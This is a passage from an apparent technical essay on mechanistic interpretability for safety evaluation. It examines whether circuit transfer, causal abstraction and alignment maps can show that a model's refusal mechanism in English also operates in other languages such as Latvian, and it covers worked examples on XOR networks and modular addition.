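The result of an exchange also depends on which connections the evaluation keeps. Suppose the search selects the edge from head A to neurons C and rejects the edge from A to another head, D. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edge from A to C. Source-level evaluation keeps all of A's outgoing edges, including the one to D, because A is the source of at least one selected edge. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies work at the level of components, as source-level evaluation does.

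They scored the strict core both ways. Source-level evaluation raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 points in the 1.4B model, where a core with about 12% accuracy on its own edges appeared nearly complete. They measured this inflation on the core, so the figures don't show how much source-level evaluation would raise an ordinary circuit's score.

A transfer test can falsely show that two mechanisms are the same. If two circuits have the same components as sources but connect them differently, source-level evaluation makes them identical, so exchanging them can't reveal the difference. Very large units cause a similar problem. Using the more common of their two search methods, Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and whole neuron blocks lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit.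 An evaluator should therefore also run the English refusal circuit on a task unrelated to refusal. If it does well there too, its success in Latvian isn't evidence about refusal.

### One circuit that holds two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues found the opposite error. They began with tasks that a model handles differently, such as adding numbers and entity binding, which means keeping track of what goes with what. A typical entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one box contains. They searched for circuits on each task and on a half-and-half mixture, always keeping the top 5% of edges. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

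| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. Of its edges, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both, and 2% in neither. The search had put two mechanisms into one circuit, and the faithfulness score did not reveal this. With a cruder search method, however, the mixed circuit for the same pair of tasks scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly covered addition.

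The same could happen within refusals. A model might refuse requests about weapons by one mechanism and requests about self-harm by another, and a search over all English refusals would return one circuit that covers both. If every Latvian refusal used only the weapons mechanism, the English circuit would still transfer to Latvian. An evaluator who saw the exchange succeed might conclude that English and Latvian share a single refusal mechanism, even though English refusals use two.

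Rai and colleagues then looked for several mechanisms inside a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the number of items or the kind of words, and compared variants that differed in one respect. A transfer failed if its shortfall exceeded the noise floor. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs:

| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
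|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

"Failure" here also means doing worse than the other variant's own circuit, so a circuit can fail and still score well. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the eighth object in a list scored 0.96 on questions about the third. This counts as a failure because the third position's own circuit scored 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1. If it counted as a success, the pair would move from "neither" to "one direction". Other failures are clearer, such as the reverse exchange, where the circuit for the third position scored 0.39 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth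 position's own circuit.

### Why the two studies agree

Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that finding two circuits doesn't establish that there are two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues warn against inferring a single mechanism from a single circuit. Both warnings can be right because a circuit only has to be sufficient to reproduce the behavior. Several sets of edges may each be sufficient for the same computation, and a single set may be sufficient for two different computations.

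The studies also changed different aspects of their inputs. Changing how common the words are doesn't change the copying rule, whereas adding a third person to a sentence or asking about a different box may change what the model has to do. The studies' results match where their tasks are most similar. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions.

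The two studies differ more in how they count. Bayat Makou and colleagues put most weight on the average advantage a circuit has on its own band, which is 2 or 3 points. But transfer can differ much more by direction. In the 1.4B model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Rai and colleagues might well have classified some of these pairs as one-way transfers. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. In their smaller study of subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

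### Sameness that fails to run both ways or to chain

Sameness is symmetric, so if the English mechanism is the same as the Latvian one, the Latvian one is the same as the English one. It is also transitive, so if the English mechanism is the same as the German one, and the German one is the same as the Latvian one, then the English and Latvian mechanisms are the same. Evaluators rely on both properties whenever they put 30 languages in one class and pool the results, but the results of the transfer test aren't guaranteed to be symmetric or transitive.

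In the 86 one-way pairs, only one of the two circuits works in place of the other. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for the first position in the list scores 0.27 on questions about the eighth, far below the 0.93 of the eighth position's own circuit. The eighth position's circuit scores 1.22 on questions about the first, above the 0.80 of the first position's own circuit. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct but partly overlap. Circuit size was the explanation for Pythia, but it can't be here because all their circuits have the same number of edges. The score of 1.22 doesn't show a good match either, since it is about as far above the full model's score of 1 as 0.80 is below it.

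Transitivity fails for the same positions when an evaluator sets a threshold for overlap. Circuits for neighboring positions have a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.76, and circuits for the first and eighth have an index of 0.41. Rai and colleagues found an index of 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the same variant, which makes 0.58 a natural threshold for "same". By that standard, each position matches the next, but the first doesn't match the eighth.

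Requiring transfer in both directions restores symmetry but not transitivity. These are the scores in Llama 3.1 8B for three of the eight positions:

| Circuit found on | Tested on second | Tested on third | Tested on eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second position | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Third position | 1.12 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Eighth position | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The noise floors reported for this task and model range from about 0.09 to 0.13. The circuits for the second and third positions transfer in both directions. So do those for the third and eighth, because their only shortfall is 0.06, which is below the noise floors. But the second position's circuit falls 0.21 short on the eighth, which is above them.

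Any rule that counts two cases as the same when they differ by no more than the noise can fail this way, because differences too small to detect can add up to one that is detectable. Sameness may still be transitive, and the test may have missed a real difference, either between the second and third positions or between the third and eighth. In that case, more data would reveal a boundary. Or the model's way of answering may change gradually along the list, with no boundary to find.

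Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, give some support to the gradual view. They studied how models answer questions like "Who loves pie?" after a list such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", and found three mechanisms at work together:

- A positional mechanism notes that pie is in the second clause and returns the name from the second clause.
- A lexical mechanism looks for the clause that contains "pie" and returns the name there.
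- A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that leads directly to "Ann".

To separate the mechanisms, the researchers copied activations between pairs of prompts built so that each mechanism would give a different answer. In a list of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the behavior in the middle, where the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. A formula that combines all three, with weights that depend on position, reproduced the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. The positional mechanism alone reached 0.44, lower than a uniform guess.

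If every prompt uses a blend of mechanisms, we can't simply say whether two neighboring positions use the same mechanism or different ones. The blend also doesn't fully explain the circuits, because it is similar at the two ends of the list and different in the middle, whereas Rai and colleagues found the least overlap between the circuits for the two ends. The positional mechanism may use different edges for "first" and "last", but neither study tested this.

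### Sorting prompts into clusters

An evaluator can make sameness symmetric and transitive by sorting prompts into groups, with each prompt in exactly one group. Rai and colleagues sorted prompts this way. For each prompt, they scored every edge, kept the smallest set of edges that held 99% of the total score, and compressed that set to 20 numbers. They then clustered prompts with similar numbers and searched for a circuit in each cluster.

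When prompts from different tasks were mixed, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, in all three models. Within tasks, clustering also separated the two variants in each of the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. But each variant clearly had its own circuit in only four of those pairs, and random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Rai and colleagues had to set the number of clusters within a task by hand, because the automatic rule typically made ten when there were only two or three variants.

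Some boundaries recur across methods. In GPT-2, their clusters for indirect object identification roughly followed which of the two names comes first, and Franco and colleagues found the same dependence with their tracing method. The clusters were less clear-cut for entity binding in Qwen2.5, where the first and eighth positions each had a cluster almost to themselves but the six in between were scattered over the remaining clusters.

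If a cluster survives these checks, the evaluator can say that one circuit accounts for the refusals in that group of tested prompts, and has reason to pool their results into one failure rate. The checks don't show that the model uses a different circuit for prompts just outside the cluster. Rai and colleagues also don't settle how to assign a new prompt to a cluster.

### Claiming coverage in one direction

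An evaluator doesn't always need symmetry. The argument about untested languages extends findings in English to other languages, so it depends on whether the English circuit accounts for refusals in those languages, and much less on whether the Latvian circuit accounts for refusals in English. The evaluator can then make a directed claim, such as "The English circuit covers Latvian, with a shortfall of 0.05."

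The Llama scores show that such claims aren't transitive either. If the English circuit covers German and the German circuit covers Latvian, the evaluator still has to test the English circuit on Latvian directly. A large enough circuit can easily achieve coverage, since the whole network covers every language. The evaluator should therefore report the circuit's size and its score on an unrelated task, as well as its faithfulness on the covered set, since checking only for a shortfall would not detect a score far above 1.

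### Reporting a degree of sameness

The remaining option is to drop the threshold and report how similar the mechanisms are. One minus the Jaccard index, which measures overlap, behaves like a distance, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If the English and German circuits have an index of 0.76, and so do the German and Latvian ones, the English and Latvian circuits must have an index of at least 1 − (0.24 + 0.24) = 0.52. This is a weak form of transitivity, because the guaranteed overlap shrinks with each step and reaches zero after five steps at 0.76 or three at 0.60.

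But overlap doesn't reliably predict whether circuits transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues found almost no correlation between overlap and transfer within a model. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, but 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Transfer scores are the better measure, although they aren't distances. Where researchers have identified the mechanisms in a blend, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, the weight of each mechanism is more informative still, because it shows what changes from one prompt to the next.

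With a graded measure, an evaluator can report that the English circuit recovers 0.9 of the refusal behavior in German and 0.6 in Latvian, without deciding which of them shares the mechanism. The scores don't translate into refusal rates, since a model with a score of 0.6 in Latvian may still always refuse in that language, partly through another mechanism. To use the scores for prediction, the evaluator would have to check across many languages whether harmful answers are more common where the English circuit recovers less of the behavior.

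## Showing that the network runs the algorithm attributed to it

Exchanging circuits can show that the parts behind English refusals also work in Latvian, but not what those parts compute. An evaluator may want to claim that the model runs a particular algorithm in both languages, such as "work out whether the request is dangerous, and decline if it is". The evaluator then has to show that this algorithm describes what happens inside the network, because the weights don't contain it as readable code. A common test uses causal abstraction, under which a network counts as running an algorithm if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect on the output as making the matching change inside the network.

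### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a task from psychology. A child or a chimpanzee sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. In the network's version, the objects are four inputs, x₁ to x₄, which are each 0 or 1. The algorithm has three variables:

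- B₁ is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if x₃ and x₄ are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 ("alike") if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.

Each variable is the output of an XNOR gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs are equal.

The network works with differences instead. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

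If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. The sum p = h₁ + h₂ is therefore 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and q = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. A second hidden layer combines the two sums, and the output is

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

This is 0.01 when exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise, so y = 0 means "alike". (The 0.99 needs its minus sign. With a plus sign, y would be 1.98 when neither pair matches, and the network would get that case wrong.)

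To compare the network with the algorithm, we need an alignment map, which specifies which activations correspond to each value of a variable. Here B₁ is 1 when h₁ = h₂, B₂ is 1 when h₃ = h₄, and C is 1 when y is 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is, so the map has to specify this.

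The test is an interchange intervention, which copies the value of one variable from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. Take (1, 1, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, and test B₁:

1. Run the algorithm on the source. The first pair differs, so B₁ = 0.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set B₁ to 0. B₂ is 1, so the answer changes from "alike" to "not alike".
3. Run the network on the source. This gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.
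4. Run the network on the base, but set h₁ to 1 and h₂ to 0. Now p = 1 and q = 0, so y = 0.01 and the answer is "not alike".
5. Compare the two answers. They agree, so this pair of inputs counts as a success.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the answers agree. The 16 possible inputs form 256 such pairs, and the answers agree on all of them for both B₁ and B₂, so the network's IIA is 100%.

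A wrong map, such as one that assigns B₁ to h₁ alone, scores lower. With the same base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source, the algorithm's answer becomes "not alike", but h₁ is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and the network still outputs "alike". Over all 256 pairs, this map has an IIA of 69%, compared with 50% for a swap that never changed anything.

Trained networks rarely have a separate group of neurons for each variable. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers could find no group of neurons that acted as B₁ or B₂ in a network that had learned the same kind of task. They found the variables after rotating the activation space, which replaces each neuron's activation with a weighted sum of many neurons' activations. A method called distributed alignment search learns the weights by adjusting them until the swaps produce the outputs that the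 algorithm requires. This method can locate a variable that is spread over many neurons, but it also means that researchers train the map to make the algorithm fit.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good fit identifies only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

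They then tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, assigning every neuron a gate consistent with its activations. This gave 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Working in the other direction, they wrote down two candidate algorithms and searched the network for neurons that could serve as the algorithms' variables. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

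The largest of these numbers overstates the problem, because some of the readings differ very little. In another network of the same size, they list 24 readings of a single circuit. One neuron computes OR in one reading and copies its first input in another. These gates differ only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1. In both readings, the neurons that supply these inputs compute NAND (not both) and NOR (neither), respectively. That combination never occurs in an ordinary run, because NAND outputs 1 whenever NOR does. An interchange intervention could produce it and rule out one of the readings.

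IIA is the stricter test, and it rules out many candidates. For that second network, the researchers tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and only four had a perfect alignment, which still left more than one possible formula.

When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. But networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it's hard to say which effect would dominate.

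### When the map does the work

Méloux and colleagues only considered maps that assign groups of neurons to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map may first transform a layer's activations by any reversible function. They proved that some map of this kind will perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that meets five conditions:

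- It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- The activations at every layer still determine what the input was.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof works because the map itself can compute the algorithm's variables. Since the activations determine the input, the map can compute from them whether the first pair matches, even if the network never does. After a swap, the map has to turn the altered variables back into activations, and it can use any unused activations that lead to the required output. For refusals, such a map could be a giant lookup table. One entry might cover the case where the danger value from prompt 42 goes into prompt 17, and return activations that produce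 "Sorry".

Such a map could exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. One experiment tested Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of identifying the indirect object. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the first name in the sentence is the one repeated later. The maps reached an IIA of about 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task, though less accurately than before training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

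Another experiment is more informative because the researchers knew which algorithm each network ran. They trained some small networks to compute a logical function as "(a and b) or (b and c)" and others to compute the same function as "b and (a or c)". With linear maps, the algorithm a network was trained to run scored almost 100%, while the alternative scored about 75% in one case and 65% in the other. With the more powerful maps, the two scores were almost the same. So the researchers could identify which algorithm a network had learned only with the linear maps.

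But training doesn't always find a map. On the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that only stores the first object before computing the answer, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. They think their maps were too small for this algorithm.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected to a simple view of computation, on which a physical system runs a program if we can pair the system's states with the program's states so that they occur in the right order. They argued that almost anything would then run almost any program. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through states r₁, r₂ and r₃, and a program passes through states A, B and A. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as r₂, the rock has run the program according to the simple view.

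David Chalmers replied that a mapping must fit what the system would do from other states, as well as one actual sequence of events. He also required each component of a program's state to correspond to its own part of the system. The rock fails both requirements. Interchange interventions test both because they change one variable at a time and create states that don't occur in ordinary runs. But as Geiger and colleagues note, the theorem shows that an unrestricted map can satisfy even these requirements for every algorithm. This makes the theorem a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, though it is also narrower because it covers only systems that already give the right answers.

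### Limits on the map

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. One reason is that each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so later parts of the network can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. The experiment with the two logic algorithms supports this restriction, as does the training history of the 410M Pythia model. That model began to learn the indirect object task after about 3,000 steps. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model improved at the task, whereas a large non-linear map scored almost 100% throughout training.

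But a linear map can miss a variable that a network uses. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, although in 2025 they knew of no variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made Pythia-1B appear to follow a rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("The woman next to the counter are"). The model doesn't write this way. But one direction in its activations separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine these directions into one coordinate that lies between them. Copying this coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man also pushes the activations toward a plural verb.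 The researchers proved that a linear map can do this whenever the two directions separate the cases clearly enough, and proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

The same thing can happen with an algorithm that a model might plausibly run. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Sutter and colleagues found a map that seemed to locate this carry in Llama 3.1 8B, because swapping the carry changed the answer by ten, as expected. Yet when they removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model may have a backup for the carry, as they acknowledge, but it probably wasn't relying on those dimensions.

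A false match of this kind could be dangerous in a safety evaluation. Suppose a model refuses English requests because they contain certain alarming words. It also has a direction that separates dangerous from harmless requests in every language, but it doesn't use this direction to decide whether to refuse. A map could link this direction to the one that controls refusal, and every test in English would seem to confirm that the model detects danger and then refuses. The evaluator would find the same danger signal in Latvian prompts and predict that the model will refuse them. But the model would answer, because the prompts don't contain the alarming English words.

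The evaluator can check for this problem by finding where unaltered prompts lie along the map's coordinates. In a genuine case, such as subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lie in the region where the model produces plural verbs. In the false cases, both groups of prompts lie in a region where the output does not change, and only the swap moves them out of it.

Another proposal is to prefer simple alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues (2025) compare this with an older debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A complex probe may learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the network, and researchers never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. The same question is open for alignment maps. An evaluator can at least train the same kind of map on a copy of the model with random weights.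 If that map scores equally well, the original result is not evidence of what the model has learned.

Simplicity matters for the algorithm too. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request in the test set except prompt 17. "Detect danger and decline, except on prompt 17" fits the results perfectly, while "detect danger and decline" has one error. But Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may predict other cases better. It also offers a possible explanation for the error, that the model represented prompt 17 as harmless. The evaluator can check this by reading the danger variable on that prompt.

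Testing the map on interventions that weren't used to train it can expose overfitting, but this depends on what the test holds back. In the Pythia experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences, and the maps still succeeded on random models. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the random 410M model but remained perfect on the trained one. The linear map also did fairly well on the trained model.

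Names are good to hold out because the algorithm is supposed to ignore them, since its variable depends only on the position of the repeated name. In the refusal example, the algorithm is supposed to ignore the language, so an evaluator should train the map in some languages and test it in others. Testing it on new prompts in the same languages would be a much weaker test.

### Judging maps by their predictions

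Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, because we can use each such map to control the network. But few of these algorithms explain much. We usually want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases we haven't observed, so they propose to judge maps by how well they support generalization and prediction, instead of setting a fixed limit on which maps are allowed. The right limits may then differ between kinds of systems and tasks.

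Their example is a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child really computes B₁ and B₂, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell "up" from "down". If the child fails, the state we took to mean "the same" meant something narrower. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps helped to predict a language model's answers on altered versions of a task. In one case, the task is to decide whether a price lies between two others, and the altered version changes the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

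This proposal could make the definition circular again, with "admissible map" in place of "mechanism". If a map counts as admissible only when its algorithm correctly predicts the model's refusals in Latvian, the evaluator can't use the map to predict them.

The circle disappears if the evaluator judges the map on other inputs first:

1. Train the map on English prompts and then freeze it.
2. Run the model partway on dangerous requests in, say, 20 other languages, and use the map to read the danger variable from the activations.
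3. Record a prediction for each request: a refusal if the variable says "dangerous" and an answer if it says "harmless".
4. Let the model finish, and compare its outputs with the predictions.
5. If the predictions were good, use the same map to make predictions for Latvian.

Step 5 is an ordinary empirical test, which the map could fail even after succeeding in step 4. The evaluator infers from the map's good record in 20 languages that it will also work in Latvian, which is reasonable only if Latvian is enough like the others.

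The map is useful only if it predicts better than a simple rule. An evaluator with results in 20 languages could predict without it that the model will refuse in Latvian, because the model usually refuses elsewhere. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the model answers 300 of 10,000 dangerous requests. Predicting a refusal every time would be right 97% of the time. If the map labels 350 requests as harmless, and the model answers 240 of these, the map's predictions are wrong 170 times (60 missed failures and 110 false alarms) and right 98.3% of the time. Overall accuracy improves only slightly, but the map identifies 80% of the failures in advance, while the simple rule identifies none.

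A high IIA doesn't guarantee such a result. IIA measures whether swapping a variable changes the output as the algorithm requires, and a map can have a high IIA even when its readings on ordinary prompts predict nothing, as in the example with masculine and feminine subjects. The evaluator therefore needs to report both IIA and how well the readings predict on ordinary prompts.

### When several explanations predict equally well

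Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to be good enough for predicting or controlling the model, so it may not matter that a network has many explanations. They compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions. They also doubt that preferring simple explanations would leave only one, since it seems wrong to dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

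For the XOR network, the pragmatic view is convincing as long as the inputs are 0 or 1. All four of these inputs have been tested, and every perfect explanation gives the right output on each. The choice between explanations matters when someone gives the network an unusual input such as 0.5, removes a neuron or trains it further.

An evaluator of refusals can never test all the inputs, so explanations that agree on every test may disagree later. Suppose every dangerous request in an English test set contains an alarming word and no harmless request does. One candidate algorithm checks for danger, and another checks for alarming English words. Their variables have the same value on every tested prompt, so every swap between those prompts has the same expected result, and any map gets the same IIA for both. More interventions on the same prompts can't separate them. New prompts can:

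| Request | If the model checks for danger | If it checks for alarming English words |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous English request with an alarming word | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless English request without one | Answers | Answers |
| "How do I shoot a portrait in low light?" | Answers | Refuses |
| Dangerous request in Latvian | Refuses | Answers |

The evaluator can next test questions on which the candidates disagree. The photography question is in English and takes almost no effort to try, and the result bears directly on what to expect in Latvian. If the model answers it and others like it, the second candidate is probably wrong.

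Other candidates will still fit the results. For example, the model might check for danger only in languages that were common in its training data, which would fit all the results in English and probably those in German and French. Tests in a few rarer languages could count against this candidate. An evaluator who can't run such tests can still predict the model's behavior on new inputs for which the remaining candidates imply the same behavior, such as dangerous requests in Spanish, without knowing which candidate is right. But the candidates imply different behavior for dangerous requests in Latvian, and a perfect IIA in English is no reason to prefer the one that implies a refusal.

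## Choosing between sameness of algorithm and sameness of implementation

An evaluator may find that a model checks for danger in both English and Latvian, but uses heads A and B in English and heads E and F in Latvian. The model then uses the same algorithm in both languages but implements it differently. The shared algorithm may be enough reason to expect refusals in Latvian, but not to expect that disabling head A will remove them.

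The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves, such as refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. The algorithmic level is the steps it takes to solve that problem, and the implementational level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. Two systems can solve the same problem on every tested prompt by different steps, for example if one checks for danger and the other checks for alarming words.

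The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar distinction to judge computer models of the mind. A program is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same answers, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Psychologists can look for evidence of strong equivalence in response times. If people take longer to add larger numbers and the program doesn't, the two probably aren't strongly equivalent.

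### Why "the same algorithm" has no single definition

To judge strong equivalence, we have to be able to tell when two algorithms are the same. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of an algorithm, under which programs in different languages could express the same algorithm and programs that compute the same function could express different ones. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2006) lists changes that leave a program essentially the same and defines an algorithm as a class of programs related by such changes. But Yanofsky conceded that whether two programs are essentially the same "is really a subjective decision".

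*When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no definition of the kind Shore wanted exists. One of its examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Given 21 and 6, the usual modern version divides 21 by 6, gets a remainder of 3, finds that 3 divides 6 exactly, and returns 3. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. It goes from 21 to 15, 9 and 3, then from 6 to 3, and stops because the two numbers are equal. The subtraction version takes more steps, and a child who hasn't learned division can carry it out. Yet most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

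Blass and colleagues think the answer depends mainly on what someone wants to do with the algorithm. Someone programming a processor that can't divide has to treat the two versions as different. A mathematician who wants to extend the method to polynomials cares mostly about the idea behind it, that each remainder is smaller than the divisor. Computer memory can also matter. If a program has to apply one function to the output of another, it can store the whole intermediate result, or save space by recomputing each character when needed, which takes more time. The difference may be minor on a large computer, but a small one may not have enough memory to run the version that stores the result.

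Even with a fixed purpose, sameness may not be transitive. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item as a pivot and separating the smaller items from the larger ones. Some versions use the median of three items as the pivot. Using five items instead of three hardly seems to make a new algorithm, and neither does using seven instead of five. But after enough of these changes, the pivot is the median of the whole list, and finding it is practically as hard as sorting. The same problem arose with the circuits for different list positions, which matched their neighbors but not the circuits at the far end.

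Comparing implementations doesn't settle the question either. On a very simple computer that represents numbers as rows of marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so both versions of Euclid's algorithm become the same program.

Evaluators can manage without an all-purpose definition of "same mechanism" because they are trying to predict a particular behavior under particular conditions. They do have to state the behavior and the conditions. Small networks that add numbers show how much the conditions can matter.

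### Two ways to add on a circle

The task is to compute a + b modulo p, which means adding a and b and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Clocks work modulo 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Most of the studies below use p = 59, where 40 + 30 gives 11.

Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer did addition modulo p by adding angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure the clock and describes another, the pizza. Both procedures place each number a on a circle at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p go around the circle.

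The clock has three steps:

1. Represent a by the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b by the point (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Multiply the coordinates to find the point at the sum of the two angles. For example, cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.
3. Give each possible answer c a score that is highest when its angle matches the sum:

Q_clock(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza starts from the same two points but never multiplies them:

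1. Represent a and b as before.
2. Average the two points. The result is cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)), which lies inside the circle at half the angle we want (or directly opposite).
3. Double the angle by taking absolute values. This works because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
4. Score each possible answer:

Q_pizza(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The name comes from step 2. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, so the network can find the sum by working out which slice of the disc contains the average. Ordinary neurons can easily take absolute values, whereas the clock's multiplication relies on attention.

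Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the pizza score contains the extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, or |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. This factor is the average's distance from the center of the circle. If a and b are almost opposite each other, their average is near the center, so the factor is close to 0.

When p = 59 and a − b = 29, the factor at frequency 1 is |cos(29π/59)|, or about 0.03. At frequency 2, it is |cos(58π/59)|, or about 0.999, because the numbers wrap around the circle twice, which puts a and b at almost the same point. The clock has no such factor at any frequency.

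Now suppose that a network adds the scores from these two frequencies with equal weight. The formulas give the following gaps between the right answer and the best wrong one when a − b = 29:

| Frequencies in use | Gap for the clock | Gap for the pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.0283 | 0.0227 |
| 2 only | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
| 1 only | 0.0057 | 0.00015 |

Both procedures give the right answer in every row. But if damage removes frequency 2, the pizza's margin is about 38 times smaller than the clock's. Random errors of about 0.001 in each score would then often change the pizza's answer but rarely the clock's. For pairs with a = b, the factor is 1 at every frequency, so the two procedures have equal margins and the same damage would affect both equally.

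An evaluator who describes both networks as "placing numbers on a circle and finding the sum" would be right about their answers under normal conditions. But that description would be a bad basis for using damage tests on a clock network to predict how damage affects a pizza network.

### What the trained networks do

Zhong and colleagues drew their evidence for two algorithms from trained networks, mainly a transformer with constant attention (Model A) and one with ordinary attention (Model B). They compared the models in three ways:

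- They measured how much the score of the right answer depends on a − b. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is 0 if the score depends only on a − b and close to 1 if a − b makes almost no difference. Model A had 0.17 and Model B had 0.85.
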